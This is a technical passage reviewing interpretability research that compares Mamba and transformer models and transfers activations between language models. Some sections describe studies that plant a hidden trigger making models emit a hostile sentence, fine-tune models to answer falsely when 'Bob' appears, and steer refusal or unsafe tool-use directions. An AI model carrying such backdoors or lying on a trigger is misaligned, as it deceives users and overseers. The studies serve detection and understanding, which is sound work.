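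On an arithmetic task, Grant exchanged activations only between GRUs. Each sequence contains the number of operations, a starting value, and then the operations with a running total after each, as in 4 + 3 = 7, + 11 = 18, − 5 = 13. Both the running total and the number of remaining operations transferred successfully between GRUs trained on this task. Swaps between the running total and the count in GRUs trained on the counting task worked less well, which is consistent with the differences between GRUs trained on different versions of the counting task.

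## Parallel interventions on pretrained Mamba and transformer models

Researchers have also looked for shared mechanisms in language models pretrained on ordinary text. They usually run the same intervention separately in a Mamba model and a transformer of similar size, then compare the results. If changing the last token of an athlete's name stops both models from naming the right sport, the models have analogous mechanisms, because the same position matters for the same behaviour. But this design doesn't transfer vectors between the models, so we don't know whether Mamba could use the transformer's representation of the name.

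### Matching features across models

The most detailed comparison, *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025), is between Pythia-160M, a 12-layer transformer, and Mamba-130M, which has 24 layers. Both models have 768-dimensional hidden states, use the same tokenizer and were trained on the same public collection of text, so architecture is the main difference between them.

The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find comparable parts of the models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each hidden state as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large set, here 24,576. Each direction is called a feature, and ideally it responds to one recognisable thing, such as the phrase "more or less".

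The team trained one autoencoder for every layer of both models, then recorded how strongly each feature responded to each of a million tokens. The match for a Pythia feature $i$ is the Mamba feature, from any layer, whose responses correlate with it best:

$$\rho_i = \max_j\ \mathrm{corr}\big(v_i^{\text{Pythia}},\ v_j^{\text{Mamba}}\big)$$

where each $v$ lists a feature's responses to the million tokens. The table gives the average of $\rho_i$ over all Pythia features, with the baselines.

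| Pythia features matched with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Mamba features | 0.681 |
| Features of a second Pythia, trained from another seed | 0.725 |
| Features from a second set of autoencoders on the same Pythia | 0.806 |
| A random autoencoder of equal size and sparsity | under 0.196 (99% confidence) |

Even two sets of autoencoders trained on the same model didn't agree perfectly. Changing the model's seed lowered the average by a further 0.081, and also changing the architecture lowered it by only 0.044 more. More than 60% of Pythia's features matched about equally well in Mamba and in the second Pythia. Matching features also tended to be at the same relative depth, so a feature from Pythia's layer 4 was most likely to have its match near Mamba's layer 8. Individual neurons matched much less well, with an average of 0.291.

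Changing architecture may reduce agreement by somewhat more than 0.044. Mamba has twice as many layers, so each Pythia feature had twice as many candidates in Mamba as in the second Pythia, and a maximum over more candidates tends to be higher. In models with 2.8 billion parameters, the average was 0.792 between architectures and 0.847 between two versions of Pythia. Agreement was lower with RWKV, another recurrent language model, which averaged 0.61 with Pythia in one direction and 0.49 in the other.

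All of this evidence is correlational. The best-matched features were mostly simple ones that respond to a single token, and both models receive the same tokens. An autoencoder trained on an untrained Pythia might also find some of these features. The random baseline doesn't test this because it replaces the autoencoder rather than the language model. Feature matching may therefore partly repeat Grant's finding that a GRU and a transformer have interchangeable embeddings, a result that didn't extend to their hidden states.

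Complex features are harder to judge. Two features can respond to the same theme but peak on different examples, which lowers their correlation. Wang and colleagues say this is why they couldn't identify any feature specific to one architecture. Their evidence that complex features match less closely relies on GPT-4o's ratings, which accounted for only 29% of the variation in human experts' ratings of 64 features.

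### How Mamba completes a repeated pair

Wang and colleagues' second experiment is a causal test of induction, the transformer mechanism from the section on associative recall. If a text contains "Ada Lovelace wrote" and later "Ada" again, the model should predict "Lovelace". Below, A is the repeated token and B is the token that follows it.

Mamba has no attention heads, so it has to do this another way. In each layer, a short convolution mixes a token's vector $x_i$ with those of the three tokens before it, and the result $c_i$ updates the layer's recurrent state $m_i$:

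$$c_i = \mathrm{SiLU}\big(\mathrm{conv}(x_i, x_{i-1}, x_{i-2}, x_{i-3})\big), \qquad m_i = F_a(c_i)\cdot m_{i-1} + F_b(c_i)$$

SiLU is a fixed nonlinear function, $F_a$ controls how much of the old state remains, and $F_b$ controls what the current token adds. Information can therefore move between positions through either the convolution or the recurrent state.

The team used path patching, a form of interchange intervention that lets a change spread only along chosen routes. They ran Mamba on the original sequence and on a corrupted one in which another token replaced B. They inserted the corrupted recurrent state from just before the second A, one layer at a time. In layer 17, this lowered the model's score for B by 8.1 to 10.2 logits (the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities), depending on how far apart the two A's were. In layer 20 it lowered the score by 0.7 to 2.0 logits,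 and in most other layers it had little effect.

They then corrupted single positions within layer 17, before and after the convolution. The table gives the range of drops in B's score over five distances, from 8 to 128 tokens.

| What they corrupted in layer 17 | At the first A | At B | At the token after B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution's output, from a run with a different B | 0.0 | under 0.1 | 9.1 to 16.8 |
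| Convolution's input, from a run with a different B | 0.0 | 9.1 to 15.2 | under 0.3 |
| Convolution's input, from a run with a different A | 8.3 to 11.4 | at most 1.5 | under 0.2 |

Before the convolution, A and B are each at their own position. The convolution moves the relevant information to the token after B, "wrote" in the example, where it enters the recurrent state. When "Ada" appears again, Mamba retrieves "Lovelace" from that state. Wang and colleagues call this the off-by-one motif. Mamba could in principle write B into the state at B's own position, and they say they don't know why the motif forms instead.

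Wang and colleagues conclude that Mamba and transformers implement the same induction algorithm, since both combine neighbouring tokens A and B, store the pair, and later use A to look up B. This is true of the algorithm in outline, but the path patching results are for Mamba only, and the transformer half of the comparison comes from earlier research on attention heads. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't quantified how similar the two circuits are.

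### Names that arrive one position late

*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) had already found the same delay in a larger Mamba, with 48 layers and 370 million parameters. The model had to complete short stories about three friends. For example, if Isaac, Lucas and Lauren visit an office, and the text stops after saying that Lauren and Isaac give a necklace "to", the next word should be "Lucas". The model was right about 96% of the time.

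To find which layers move names between positions, the researchers blocked every layer from passing on the relevant information, then unblocked layers one at a time until accuracy returned to about 90%. Layer 39 was always the first they had to restore. Corrupting separate parts of its convolution showed that the convolution shifts each name one position forward.

They then tried to change the answer by editing a name inside layer 39. For every name, they averaged the inputs to the layer's recurrent state at the position after the name. Subtracting one name's average and adding another's made the model prefer the new name more than 95% of the time. The edit worked at the position after the name, which confirms the shift by intervention. It also shows that a fixed vector can represent a name in this layer, the kind of structure a linear alignment map between two models would need.

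The averages worked at any of the first three name positions but transferred poorly between those positions and the last two, where the names appear for the second time. Mamba's vector for "Isaac" therefore also depends on whether the name has appeared before. A map trained only on first mentions might fail on second mentions.

In the transformer GPT-2 small, attention heads called name movers play the corresponding role. According to *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), they attend from the final "to" back to the earlier names and mainly copy the name that occurs only once. Other heads suppress the wrong name, as *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) describes. In Mamba, layer 39 also moves the relevant information to the final token. When Ensign and Garriga-Alonso cut all of its connections from other positions in a reduced version of the circuit, accuracy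 fell only from 85.2% to 83.8%.

Both models bring the answer to the end of the sentence, but they take it from different places. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso repeated only one of their interventions on GPT-2 small. In both models, they could remove about half the layers with little effect on accuracy, but we can't tell from this whether the remaining layers work alike.

Wang and colleagues found the off-by-one motif on this task in Mamba-130M as well. In later work, Arora and colleagues trained small Mambas on associative recall, and these also linked keys to values one token late. Because the delay has appeared at several model sizes and on several tasks, it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

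### Recalling and editing facts

A closer parallel comparison comes from Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, who ran the same experiments on Mamba-2.8b and on Pythia-2.8b. They gave each model a prompt such as "Michael Jordan professionally played" and saved its hidden states. Next they replaced the subject with Pelé, so that the answer changed from basketball to soccer, and restored one saved state at a time. The indirect effect of a state $h$ is

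$$\mathrm{IE}(h) = \frac{p^*_{h}(o) - p^*(o)}{p(o) - p^*(o)}$$

where $o$ is the original answer, $p$ its probability on the original prompt, $p^*$ its probability on the changed prompt, and $p^*_h$ its probability after the restoration. If these were 0.8, 0.1 and 0.45, for instance, the effect would be 0.5, meaning that the one state had recovered half the difference.

Averaged over 400 facts, interventions on Mamba had especially strong effects at the last token of the subject in early to middle layers and at the last token of the prompt in late layers, as they do in transformers. The second result is unsurprising, because a late state at the end of the prompt already contains the results of most of the computation. The first is more informative because it suggests that Mamba gathers the relevant information about Michael Jordan at "Jordan" and passes it on later.

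The models differed in which components had strong effects at each position. In a transformer, the MLPs have strong effects at the subject's last token but not at the end of the prompt. No Mamba component showed this pattern strongly. Each Mamba layer combines a recurrent path with a gate that controls how much passes through, and the layer's output matrix mattered at both positions.

Sharma and colleagues also edited facts with ROME, a method designed for transformers. ROME treats a weight matrix $W$ as a memory that returns a value $v$ for each key $k$. To insert a false fact, such as Emmanuel Macron being president of England, it adds a matrix $\Delta$ of rank one so that

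$$(W+\Delta)\,k_* \approx v_*$$

Here $k_*$ is the vector that reaches the matrix at "Macron", and $v_*$ is a vector that leads the model to answer "England". On 2,000 such edits, the method worked in Mamba across a range of early and middle layers and on any of three matrices in a layer, with the best results from the output matrix. In many cases the model also gave the new answer when the prompt was reworded, and its answers about neighbouring facts did not change.

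Successful edits are weaker evidence than restored states that the two architectures share a mechanism. Sharma and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the places where patching has the largest effect aren't necessarily the best places to edit. An edit also changes a model's own weights, using a value vector optimised for that model, so it can succeed in both architectures even if their representations of Macron have nothing in common.

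The third test approximated each model's computation from subject to answer with one linear map per relation, estimated from five examples. The map gave the right answer for more than half the facts in 10 of 26 relations in Mamba and 11 of 26 in Pythia. It failed in both models for relations with many possible answers. The two models are similar here in how complicated their computations are, but the maps may be quite different.

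Sharma and colleagues couldn't fully reproduce one common transformer experiment, attention knockout, which stops one position from attending to another. We can see the difficulty by writing out Mamba's recurrent state as a sum over earlier tokens:

$$m_i = \sum_{k\le i}\Big(\prod_{j=k+1}^{i} F_a(c_j)\Big)\cdot F_b(c_k)$$

Deleting the term for token $k$ resembles blocking attention to position $k$, except that the convolution has already copied token $k$ into the next few terms. The off-by-one results suggest that one of those later terms may be the one that matters. Sharma and colleagues instead blocked a token's information from reaching any later position. In this cruder test, on 700 facts, information from the subject moved to later tokens mainly in layers 43 to 48, roughly as they expected from transformers.

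A year later, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) adapted attention knockout to Mamba and Mamba-2 in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*. They report that some patterns appear in every model they inspected, while others differ between Mamba and transformers. These results support some of the 2024 findings, but a finding about how facts move in transformers may not hold in Mamba.

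Sharma and colleagues suspect that the task explains the common pattern. A model that reads from left to right can't recognise a subject before its last token arrives, so that position is a natural place to look up facts about the subject. If this is right, other left-to-right architectures should also use that position, but they wouldn't necessarily encode the facts in the same way.

### Steering and reading hidden states

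Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tested methods that treat a model more as a whole. One was steering, which adds a vector to the hidden state to encourage a behaviour. For a behaviour $z$, the vector is the difference between average hidden states on examples with and without it:

$$v = \mathbb{E}[h \mid z] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{not } z]$$

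One study tested steering on seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy, in a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model and BTLM-3b, a transformer pretrained on the same text. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM, and it barely affected sycophancy or refusal in either model. At about 7 billion parameters, RWKV responded less than the transformer Llama 2 on some behaviours, but more steadily.

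In recurrent models, the same subtraction also works on the recurrent state. Adding a state vector made from "Use French" minus "Write in English" led RWKV to respond in French to a request for a story about dogs. Steering both the hidden state and the recurrent state had less effect than the sum of their separate effects. Paulo and colleagues suggest that this is because steering the hidden state already changes the recurrent state.

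They also fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM on eleven tasks to give false answers whenever the prompt contained the name "Bob". Linear probes trained on easy "Alice" prompts, which the models answered truthfully, could still pick out the correct answer on harder "Bob" prompts. A logistic regression probe scored 0.76 in Mamba and 0.69 in BTLM, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Paulo and colleagues fitted the vectors separately to each model for both steering, which is causal, and probing, which is correlational. They did not add a vector from BTLM to Mamba. They describe their results as similar but not identical to those for transformers, and note that they didn't study circuits. Such results show that behaviours and answers lie along usable directions in both kinds of model, but don't establish whether a map could match one model's directions to the other's.

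### Attention and recurrence in the same model

Many newer language models, such as IBM's Granite 4.0, are hybrids that contain both attention and recurrent layers. Researchers can use them to study what each type of layer does within the same model.

*Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025) tested which layers of hybrid attention and state space models retrieve information from earlier in the text. Retrieval stayed nearly perfect with as few as 15% of the attention heads, but failed when all of them were removed. The paper concludes that the state space layers don't contribute to retrieval.

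That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. Removing all attention shows that the recurrent layers can't retrieve the information by themselves. They might still be necessary for retrieval, for example by computing information that the attention layers use to locate it.

*Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found evidence that recurrent layers help determine what a model retrieves. In the hybrids it examined, attention performs the retrieval, but layers of linear attention, a recurrent form with a fixed-size state, carry the target of the search. These layers build the hidden state at the final position, and an attention layer forms its query from that state.

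Given these results, the circuits that earlier studies found in pure Mamba models may be a poor guide to the Mamba layers of a hybrid. A pure Mamba has to store "Lovelace" in its recurrent state and return it when "Ada" reappears. In a hybrid, attention can retrieve the answer directly from the text, so the recurrent layers can specialise in something else.

Hybrid models also show that an attention layer can use a recurrent layer's output. But the two kinds of layer were trained together, so training could adjust each to the other. When a Mamba model and a transformer are trained separately, training can't adjust their representations to each other in this way.

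### What the delay would do to a swap

These studies make a reasonable case that Mamba and transformer models learn similar features and broadly similar algorithms. The models respond to many of the same things at similar relative depths. They look up facts at the end of a subject's name, and they complete repeated pairs by storing neighbouring tokens together. The case is weaker for complex features, which correlate less well between the models, and for individual components, which divide the work differently.

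As with associative recall, the one-token delay is a problem for any experiment that swaps states at matching positions. After the first stage of induction, a transformer's hidden state at "Lovelace" also encodes the preceding "Ada", whereas Mamba combines the two names one token later, at "wrote".

Suppose we could perfectly translate the vectors for individual tokens between the two models. If we moved the transformer's state at "Lovelace" into Mamba just before layer 17, the swap might work, because Mamba could use the part that represents "Lovelace" and would still take "Ada" from its own earlier position. If we instead moved Mamba's state at "Lovelace" into the transformer, it would carry almost no information about "Ada", because corrupting "Ada" there had little effect on Mamba's answer. The transformer's attention would then be unlikely to find the pair when "Ada" appeared again.

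None of these studies ran such a swap, so these are predictions. The obvious correction, pairing the transformer's state at one token with the output of Mamba's convolution at the next, may not be enough because it uses a fixed shift. For names that span several tokens, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found signs that layer 39 stores information after the name's first token rather than after its last. Sharma and colleagues, by contrast, found the largest effects on facts at the subject's last token. The right pairing of positions may therefore depend on the layer and the kind of information, and a swap at matching positions could fail merely because those were the wrong positions to compare.

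## Activations carried from one pretrained language model to another

In some experiments, unlike the parallel interventions, researchers take a hidden state from one pretrained language model, translate it, insert it into another, and measure how the second model's output changes. So far they have done this mainly between transformers.

### How a transfer works

Researchers run both models on the same texts and save pairs of hidden states, $h_S(x)$ from a layer of the sender and $h_R(x)$ from a layer of the receiver. They fit a map $T$ from the sender's states to the receiver's by direct matching, as in some stitching studies. The map is often affine, $T(h) = Ah + b$, though some researchers use a small nonlinear network.

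There are two main ways to insert the result. In replacement, the translated state overwrites the receiver's own state. In steering, the researchers translate a steering vector $v$ from the sender and add it to the receiver's state with strength $\alpha$:

$$h_R \leftarrow h_R + \alpha\,\frac{Av}{\lVert Av\rVert}$$

The constant $b$ drops out because $v$ is the difference between two averages, and $b$ shifts both equally.

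Any insertion can disturb a model, so a change in output proves little without a control. As a control, researchers may insert the translated state of an unrelated input, or a random vector of the same length. They can also insert the receiver's own state, which should change nothing unless the method of insertion is at fault.

### Four transformers and one modest success

*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, by Fernando Cárdenas Piepereit, compares models from four developers. Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B are decoders, which read text from left to right and predict the next token. FLAN-T5-base also has an encoder, in which each position can attend to both earlier and later positions. The activation states used from FLAN-T5-base came from its encoder.

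Cárdenas Piepereit trained a small nonlinear network to translate one language model's middle-layer states into another's, using one vector per question. In the first test, retrieval, the translated state for a new question had to be closer to the receiving model's own state for that question than to its states for 19 other questions.

In the second test, which measured generation, Cárdenas Piepereit gave the receiver only the prompt "Answer:", replaced the hidden state at the prompt's last position with the translated state of a question, and had the receiver generate 25 tokens. A trial succeeded if the receiver's representation of this text was closest to its representation of the injected question. The control used the state of a fixed wrong question. Each pair had 30 trials, from ten questions and three random seeds.

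| Sender and receiver | Right state retrieved | Generation, right question injected | Generation, control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 into Phi-3 | 45% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2 into Mistral | 50% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3 into Mistral | 45% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2 into FLAN-T5 | 5% | not tested | not tested |

Guessing would be right 5% of the time in either test, and an untrained map retrieved the right state 5% to 15% of the time. Retrieval therefore worked between the decoders and failed for FLAN-T5, but only one of the three decoder pairs showed an effect on generation.

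That effect is seven successes in 30 trials, against none in the control. The p-value is 0.016, or 0.047 after correction for testing three pairs. With six successes, the corrected value would have been 0.094, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The test also treats the 30 trials as independent, but each question appears three times, so the seven successes could come from as few as three questions. The texts of all the trials are public, so this is easy to check.

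Even the successful trials mostly transferred only a rough topic. After receiving the state for a question about the square of 9, Phi-3 wrote about the area of a triangle. A question about the wheels on a bicycle led to text about how many legs animals have. Cárdenas Piepereit therefore claims only that an activation pattern had a causal effect, not that its meaning carried over.

The failures with Mistral are hard to interpret. Cárdenas Piepereit suggests several possible causes, including the choice of layer and the models' different sizes. But the study reports no condition in which Mistral received its own state for a question. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the translation was bad or inserting a single state at that position has little effect on Mistral.

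### A CKA score that came out backwards

In the same study, CKA, the geometric similarity score, failed for Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, the only pair with a full untrained baseline. In the middle layers, it was much higher between the untrained models (0.81 to 0.82) than between the trained ones (0.013 to 0.015). The nearest-neighbour score was instead higher for the trained models (0.18 to 0.30) than for the untrained ones (0.05 to 0.06).

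Cárdenas Piepereit blames a few neurons with very large activations. The formula for CKA in terms of principal components shows how they could have this effect. If one component has nearly all the variance in each network, the other terms hardly count and

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \langle u^X_1, u^Y_1\rangle^2$$

CKA then depends only on the two largest components. If these respond to different inputs, CKA is close to zero even if the rest of the states match closely.

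Outliers can explain the low score for the trained models, but the high score for the untrained ones probably comes from using too few inputs for the number of neurons. The similarity analysis used 24 pairs of words or concepts, so at most 48 inputs, while the two models have 896 and 768 neurons per hidden state. By the reasoning Gröger and colleagues applied to wide networks, pure noise with these dimensions would give a CKA of about 0.94 or higher, so the untrained models' score of 0.81 is not evidence that they are alike.

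This also weakens the study's evidence that architecture affects similarity. CKA was higher among the three decoders (0.16 to 0.42) than between any of them and FLAN-T5 (at most 0.11), but the two ranges overlap on the nearest-neighbour score.

The study has a single author, who disclosed that AI agents wrote and ran the code, did the statistics and drafted the text. Phi-3 and Mistral ran in a compressed 4-bit form because of memory limits. All four models are transformers, so the "architecture" in the title refers to variants of one design. The study did not test whether a transformer could use the state of a recurrent network.

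### Replacing the whole state

Whole-state replacement can fail even between closely related models. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (Zhang and Xin, 2026) used two transformers from the same family, with Pythia-160M as the sender and Pythia-410M as the receiver. They share a tokenizer, so their states line up position by position. The linear map produced translated states close in direction to the real ones, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97. Pythia-410M then answered 396 questions that require combining several facts.

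| What Pythia-410M received at layer 16 | Answers containing the right one |
|---|---|
| No insertion | 8.84% |
| Its own states | 8.84% |
| Translated states, added weakly to its own | 9.26% |
| A partial blend of translated states and its own | 4.88% |
| Translated states in place of its own | 0.25% |
| The same, rescaled to the usual length | 0.76% |
| Translated states from the wrong question | 0.52% |
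| Random vectors of the usual length | 0.00% |

Inserting the receiver's own states did no harm, so the insertion method works. The translated states were about 80 times too short because Zhang and Xin had trained the map on states scaled to length 1, but correcting the length hardly helped.

A cosine similarity of 0.97 still leaves a substantial error. Even when the translated state has the same length as the true state, its component perpendicular to the true state is nearly a quarter of that length. If all hidden states share a large common component, that component may account for most of the 0.97, while the error may cover much of what distinguishes one question from another. States from the wrong questions did about as badly as those from the right ones, which fits this explanation, although both scores were so close to zero that they could not have differed much.

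The weak addition is less informative because its apparent gain over no insertion could easily be chance. Pythia-410M also already had the whole question in its input, and the sender was the smaller model. When the receiver received the sender's notes as ordinary text, it scored 8.33%, so there may have been nothing useful to transfer.

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) replaced whole states with much less damage. They fitted affine maps in both directions between a smaller and a larger model of the same family, with a penalty that encouraged each map to undo the other. They measured the next-token prediction loss on web text.

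| Models | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller's states into larger | Larger's states into smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

The GPT-2 pair did best. GPT-2 medium, running on the smaller model's states, predicted text about as well as the smaller model did alone. For Gemma, the rise from 2.36 to 3.28 means the larger model typically gave the correct token about 2.5 times less probability. None of the joined models predicted text better than the smaller model alone.

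Translating the smaller model's states into the larger model's space and back raised the loss by less than 1%. The states never passed through the larger model's layers, so this result mainly shows that the second map can undo the first. It does not test whether the larger model can use the translated states.

Chen and colleagues' maps may have worked better than Zhang and Xin's because Chen's team trained theirs on states at their natural length and chose the receiver's layer by how well it correlated with the sender's. Predicting web text is probably also an easier test, since nearby words are often enough to predict the next token, whereas a question that combines several facts leaves less room for error.

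### Transferring a planted behaviour

In a post on the forum LessWrong, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues replaced activations in models in which they had planted a behaviour. They fine-tuned two Llama 3.2 models (1B and 3B) and two Qwen 2.5 models (0.5B and 1.5B) to respond with a fixed hostile sentence when the prompt contained one tag, and normally when it contained another. They then trained a small nonlinear network to translate activations from the smaller model of each pair to the larger one.

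The Llama experiment replaced the 3B model's states at layer 11 with translated states from layer 5 of the 1B model. GPT-4o-mini rated how close the resulting text was in meaning to the model's usual response, on a scale up to 5. The ratings averaged 3.75 for normal prompts and 4.34 for prompts with the trigger. They fell to 1.50 and 1.00 in a control that replaced every state with the prompt's average state. The translated states therefore carried the trigger and enough other information to keep the text coherent.

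Their best-known figure is a 96% success rate for transferring "steering vectors", though the experiment was a local replacement. They took the smaller model's states at the harmless tag, translated them, and wrote them over the larger model's states at the trigger. The rate covers only prompts on which the larger model's own harmless states already suppressed the behaviour. These were roughly 80% of the triggered prompts, so the transfer worked on about three-quarters of all triggered prompts.

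A trial counted as a success if the hostile sentence didn't appear. A bad translation that merely erased the trigger would also pass, so the 96% success rate is hard to interpret without a comparison with random vectors inserted at the same positions. The ratings for whole-state replacement are better evidence of transfer, because that test required the translated states to produce the behaviour as well as remove it.

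The kind of map mattered too. An affine map came close to the nonlinear one for Llama but fell far behind for Qwen. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) report in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* that *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (2025) also had mixed or negative results with affine maps.

### Steering with a translated direction

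Bello and colleagues had more success with affine maps. They fitted one from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B on ten million tokens of general text, rather than on examples of the behaviour they wanted to transfer. Vectors translated with this map could make the larger model write about dogs, for instance. A translated vector for changing how often the model refused requests worked about as well as one learned in the larger model itself, although each point in that comparison averages only 15 responses. On most of a set of multiple-choice tasks, the two kinds of vector changed the larger model's preferences in similar ways.

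Bello and colleagues hypothesize that an affine map connects the states of any two models with the same tokenizer and training data. They leave open whether this extends to other model families, where different tokenizers are a major obstacle.

Chen and colleagues used the same Gemma pair to change the language of a response. For each language, they took the difference between the model's average states on text in that language and on English text, using 100 translated examples. They steered the model on 163 prompts, none of which asked for a particular language. The translated vectors worked on average, but the results were split between languages where they did nearly as well as native vectors and languages where they had almost no effect. Transfer tended to work better for more common languages. Instructions about the format of a response transferred less well.

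Chen and colleagues took only the direction of the change from the other model. They set its strength by measuring the receiver's own states on text in the target language, so the map didn't have to get the strength right.

*PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026), a study of directions associated with unsafe use of software tools, uses the largest models so far. It covers three pairs, Qwen3.5 (9B to 27B), Ministral-3 (8B to 14B) and Llama-3.1 (8B to 70B), and reports successful transfers in models of up to 70 billion parameters. The team fitted the affine maps only on harmless requests, so the maps couldn't have learned the behaviour from their training data. That remains possible for Oozeer and colleagues' maps.

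However, Bonás and colleagues tuned the layer and strength separately for each receiver. For the Llama pair, they chose a layer almost at the end of the 80-layer receiver, where a direction can change the output without much further computation, so a successful transfer there is weak evidence that the two models process the information alike.

### Why directions transfer more easily than states

A short calculation explains much of the gap between steering and replacement. Suppose an affine map misses the receiver's true state by $r(x)$ on input $x$:

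$$h_R(x) = A\,h_S(x) + b + r(x)$$

Replacement deletes $r(x)$ from the receiver's state. If $r(x)$ contains a fact that later layers need, the answer will be wrong, however small the average error. A steering vector, by contrast, is a difference between averages. Averaging the equation over examples with the behaviour (+) and without it (−), then subtracting, gives

$$v_R = A\,v_S + (\bar r_+ - \bar r_-)$$

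where $v_S$ and $v_R$ are the native steering vectors of the two models. Errors that have nothing to do with the behaviour mostly cancel. The translation is poor only if the map misses something systematic about the behaviour itself. This could explain the languages that failed to transfer, since a small model may barely distinguish a rare language in the first place.

Unlike replacement, steering also leaves the receiver's own state in place and lets the researcher adjust the strength $\alpha$. If the translated direction is at 60 degrees to the native one, it pushes the state only half as far in the right direction. Doubling $\alpha$ makes up the difference, provided the sideways push does no harm.

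Replacing states also requires translating far more information than steering does. A steering vector is the same for every prompt, and the receiver supplies everything else. In Zhang and Xin's experiment, the translated states had to specify which question the receiver was answering and which facts it had read. Oozeer and colleagues' experiment with a planted behaviour is an intermediate case. They replaced whole states, but trained the map on the same narrow set of prompts that had taught both models the behaviour, so it had much less variety to translate.

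Two models can therefore pass a steering test but fail a replacement test. Using the same maps between the Gemma models, Chen and colleagues found that steering transferred well for many languages but replacing the whole state made the larger model much worse.

### Copies of one language model

Grant swapped states between toxic and nontoxic copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which share an architecture, so architecture cannot explain differences in how well the swaps worked. The copies also started from the same pretrained weights, and therefore the same coordinates, so even a map that changes nothing might have translated between them fairly well. Toxic copies still exchanged states less well with nontoxic copies than with other toxic copies, which suggests that fine-tuning alone can make states less interchangeable.

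Grant used three seeds for each kind of fine-tuning. Each copy continued 32-token passages for 64 tokens, and the score after a swap measured how well the target model predicted the tokens the source model had generated.

This scoring can overstate how much the swap transferred, because the target model then read the source's text instead of its own and could predict some of the later tokens from that text alone. Comparing pairs is therefore more informative than looking at the absolute scores, though toxic copies may predict each other's text better simply because they write alike.

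### Between transformers and state space models

No published study seems to have carried activations between a transformer and a state space model that were trained separately, although one could exist among recent preprints. The closest work is distillation, in which a new Mamba model learns to imitate a trained transformer.

Two examples are *Attention to Mamba* (2026) and *Data Efficient Any Transformer-to-Mamba Distillation via Attention Bridge* (2025). Both rely on a resemblance between Mamba and linear attention, in which each token adds a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$ to a running state that a query $q_i$ then reads. Mamba's update has a similar form:

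$$M_i = M_{i-1} + k_iv_i^{\mathsf T}, \qquad M_i = \Lambda_iM_{i-1} + B_ix_i^{\mathsf T}$$

The matrix $\Lambda_i$ controls how much of its old state Mamba keeps. When $\Lambda_i$ is the identity, Mamba keeps all of it, and the two updates match. Mamba's $B_i$ then corresponds to the key, its input $x_i$ to the value, and $C_i$, which reads the state, to the query.

This correspondence suggests translating keys, values and queries between the two designs instead of whole hidden states. But ordinary attention doesn't reduce exactly to the linear form, and Mamba's state normally does fade. Successful distillation shows that Mamba can learn to imitate a transformer when training adjusts it to fit one, but a Mamba model trained by itself may learn states that a transformer can't use.

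## What a successful or failed swap proves

A swap's score is only indirect evidence of whether two networks share a representation. A swap can succeed even if they don't, because the alignment map, or the altered state it creates, can drive the network in a way its own computation never would. A swap can also fail between networks that do share a representation if the map is too rigid or the experimenter swapped the wrong part.

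### How a linear map can fit the wrong algorithm

The conclusion can depend heavily on the map, as it did when Grant and colleagues compared two counting algorithms, one that keeps a running count and one that keeps separate tallies of demonstrations and responses. The table gives the IIA for each variable with two kinds of map.

| Task the GRUs learned | Map | Running count | Demonstration tally | Response tally |
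|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tokens for demonstrations and responses | Rotation | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Separate tokens for demonstrations and responses | Any invertible linear map | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| One token for both | Rotation | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| One token for both | Any invertible linear map | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

With separate tokens, rotations fit the running count clearly better than the two tallies, while linear maps fit both algorithms almost equally well. With one shared token, linear maps fit both at over 95% and rotations fit neither. Grant and colleagues suggest that this happens because the running count is the difference between the two tallies, so a linear map can compute the count from the tallies.

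A made-up network with two neurons shows how this can mislead. Its count neuron holds the running count, demonstrations minus responses, and controls the output. Its total neuron holds a tenth of the number of demonstrations and responses so far, and affects nothing. The target state, after 5 demonstrations and 2 responses, is (3, 0.7). The source state, after 8 demonstrations and 4 responses, is (4, 1.2). If the network kept separate tallies of demonstrations and responses, replacing the target's 5 demonstrations with the source's 8 should leave 8 − 2 = 6 responses to make.

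The network keeps no tallies that it uses, but a linear map can compute them:

$$\text{demonstrations} = \frac{\text{count} + 10\cdot\text{total}}{2}, \qquad \text{responses} = \frac{10\cdot\text{total} - \text{count}}{2}$$

Swapping the demonstration tally and converting back gives the state (6, 1.0), and the network makes six more responses, as the wrong algorithm predicts. This happens because the map amplifies tenfold a faint trace that the network doesn't use. A rotation can't do this, because a swap through a rotation never moves the target state further than its distance from the source state. That distance is about 1.12 here, but the count neuron would have to rise by 3.

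Rotations don't always separate the algorithms so well. In LSTMs trained with one shared token, they scored 0.96 for the running count, but also 0.86 and 0.80 for the tallies.

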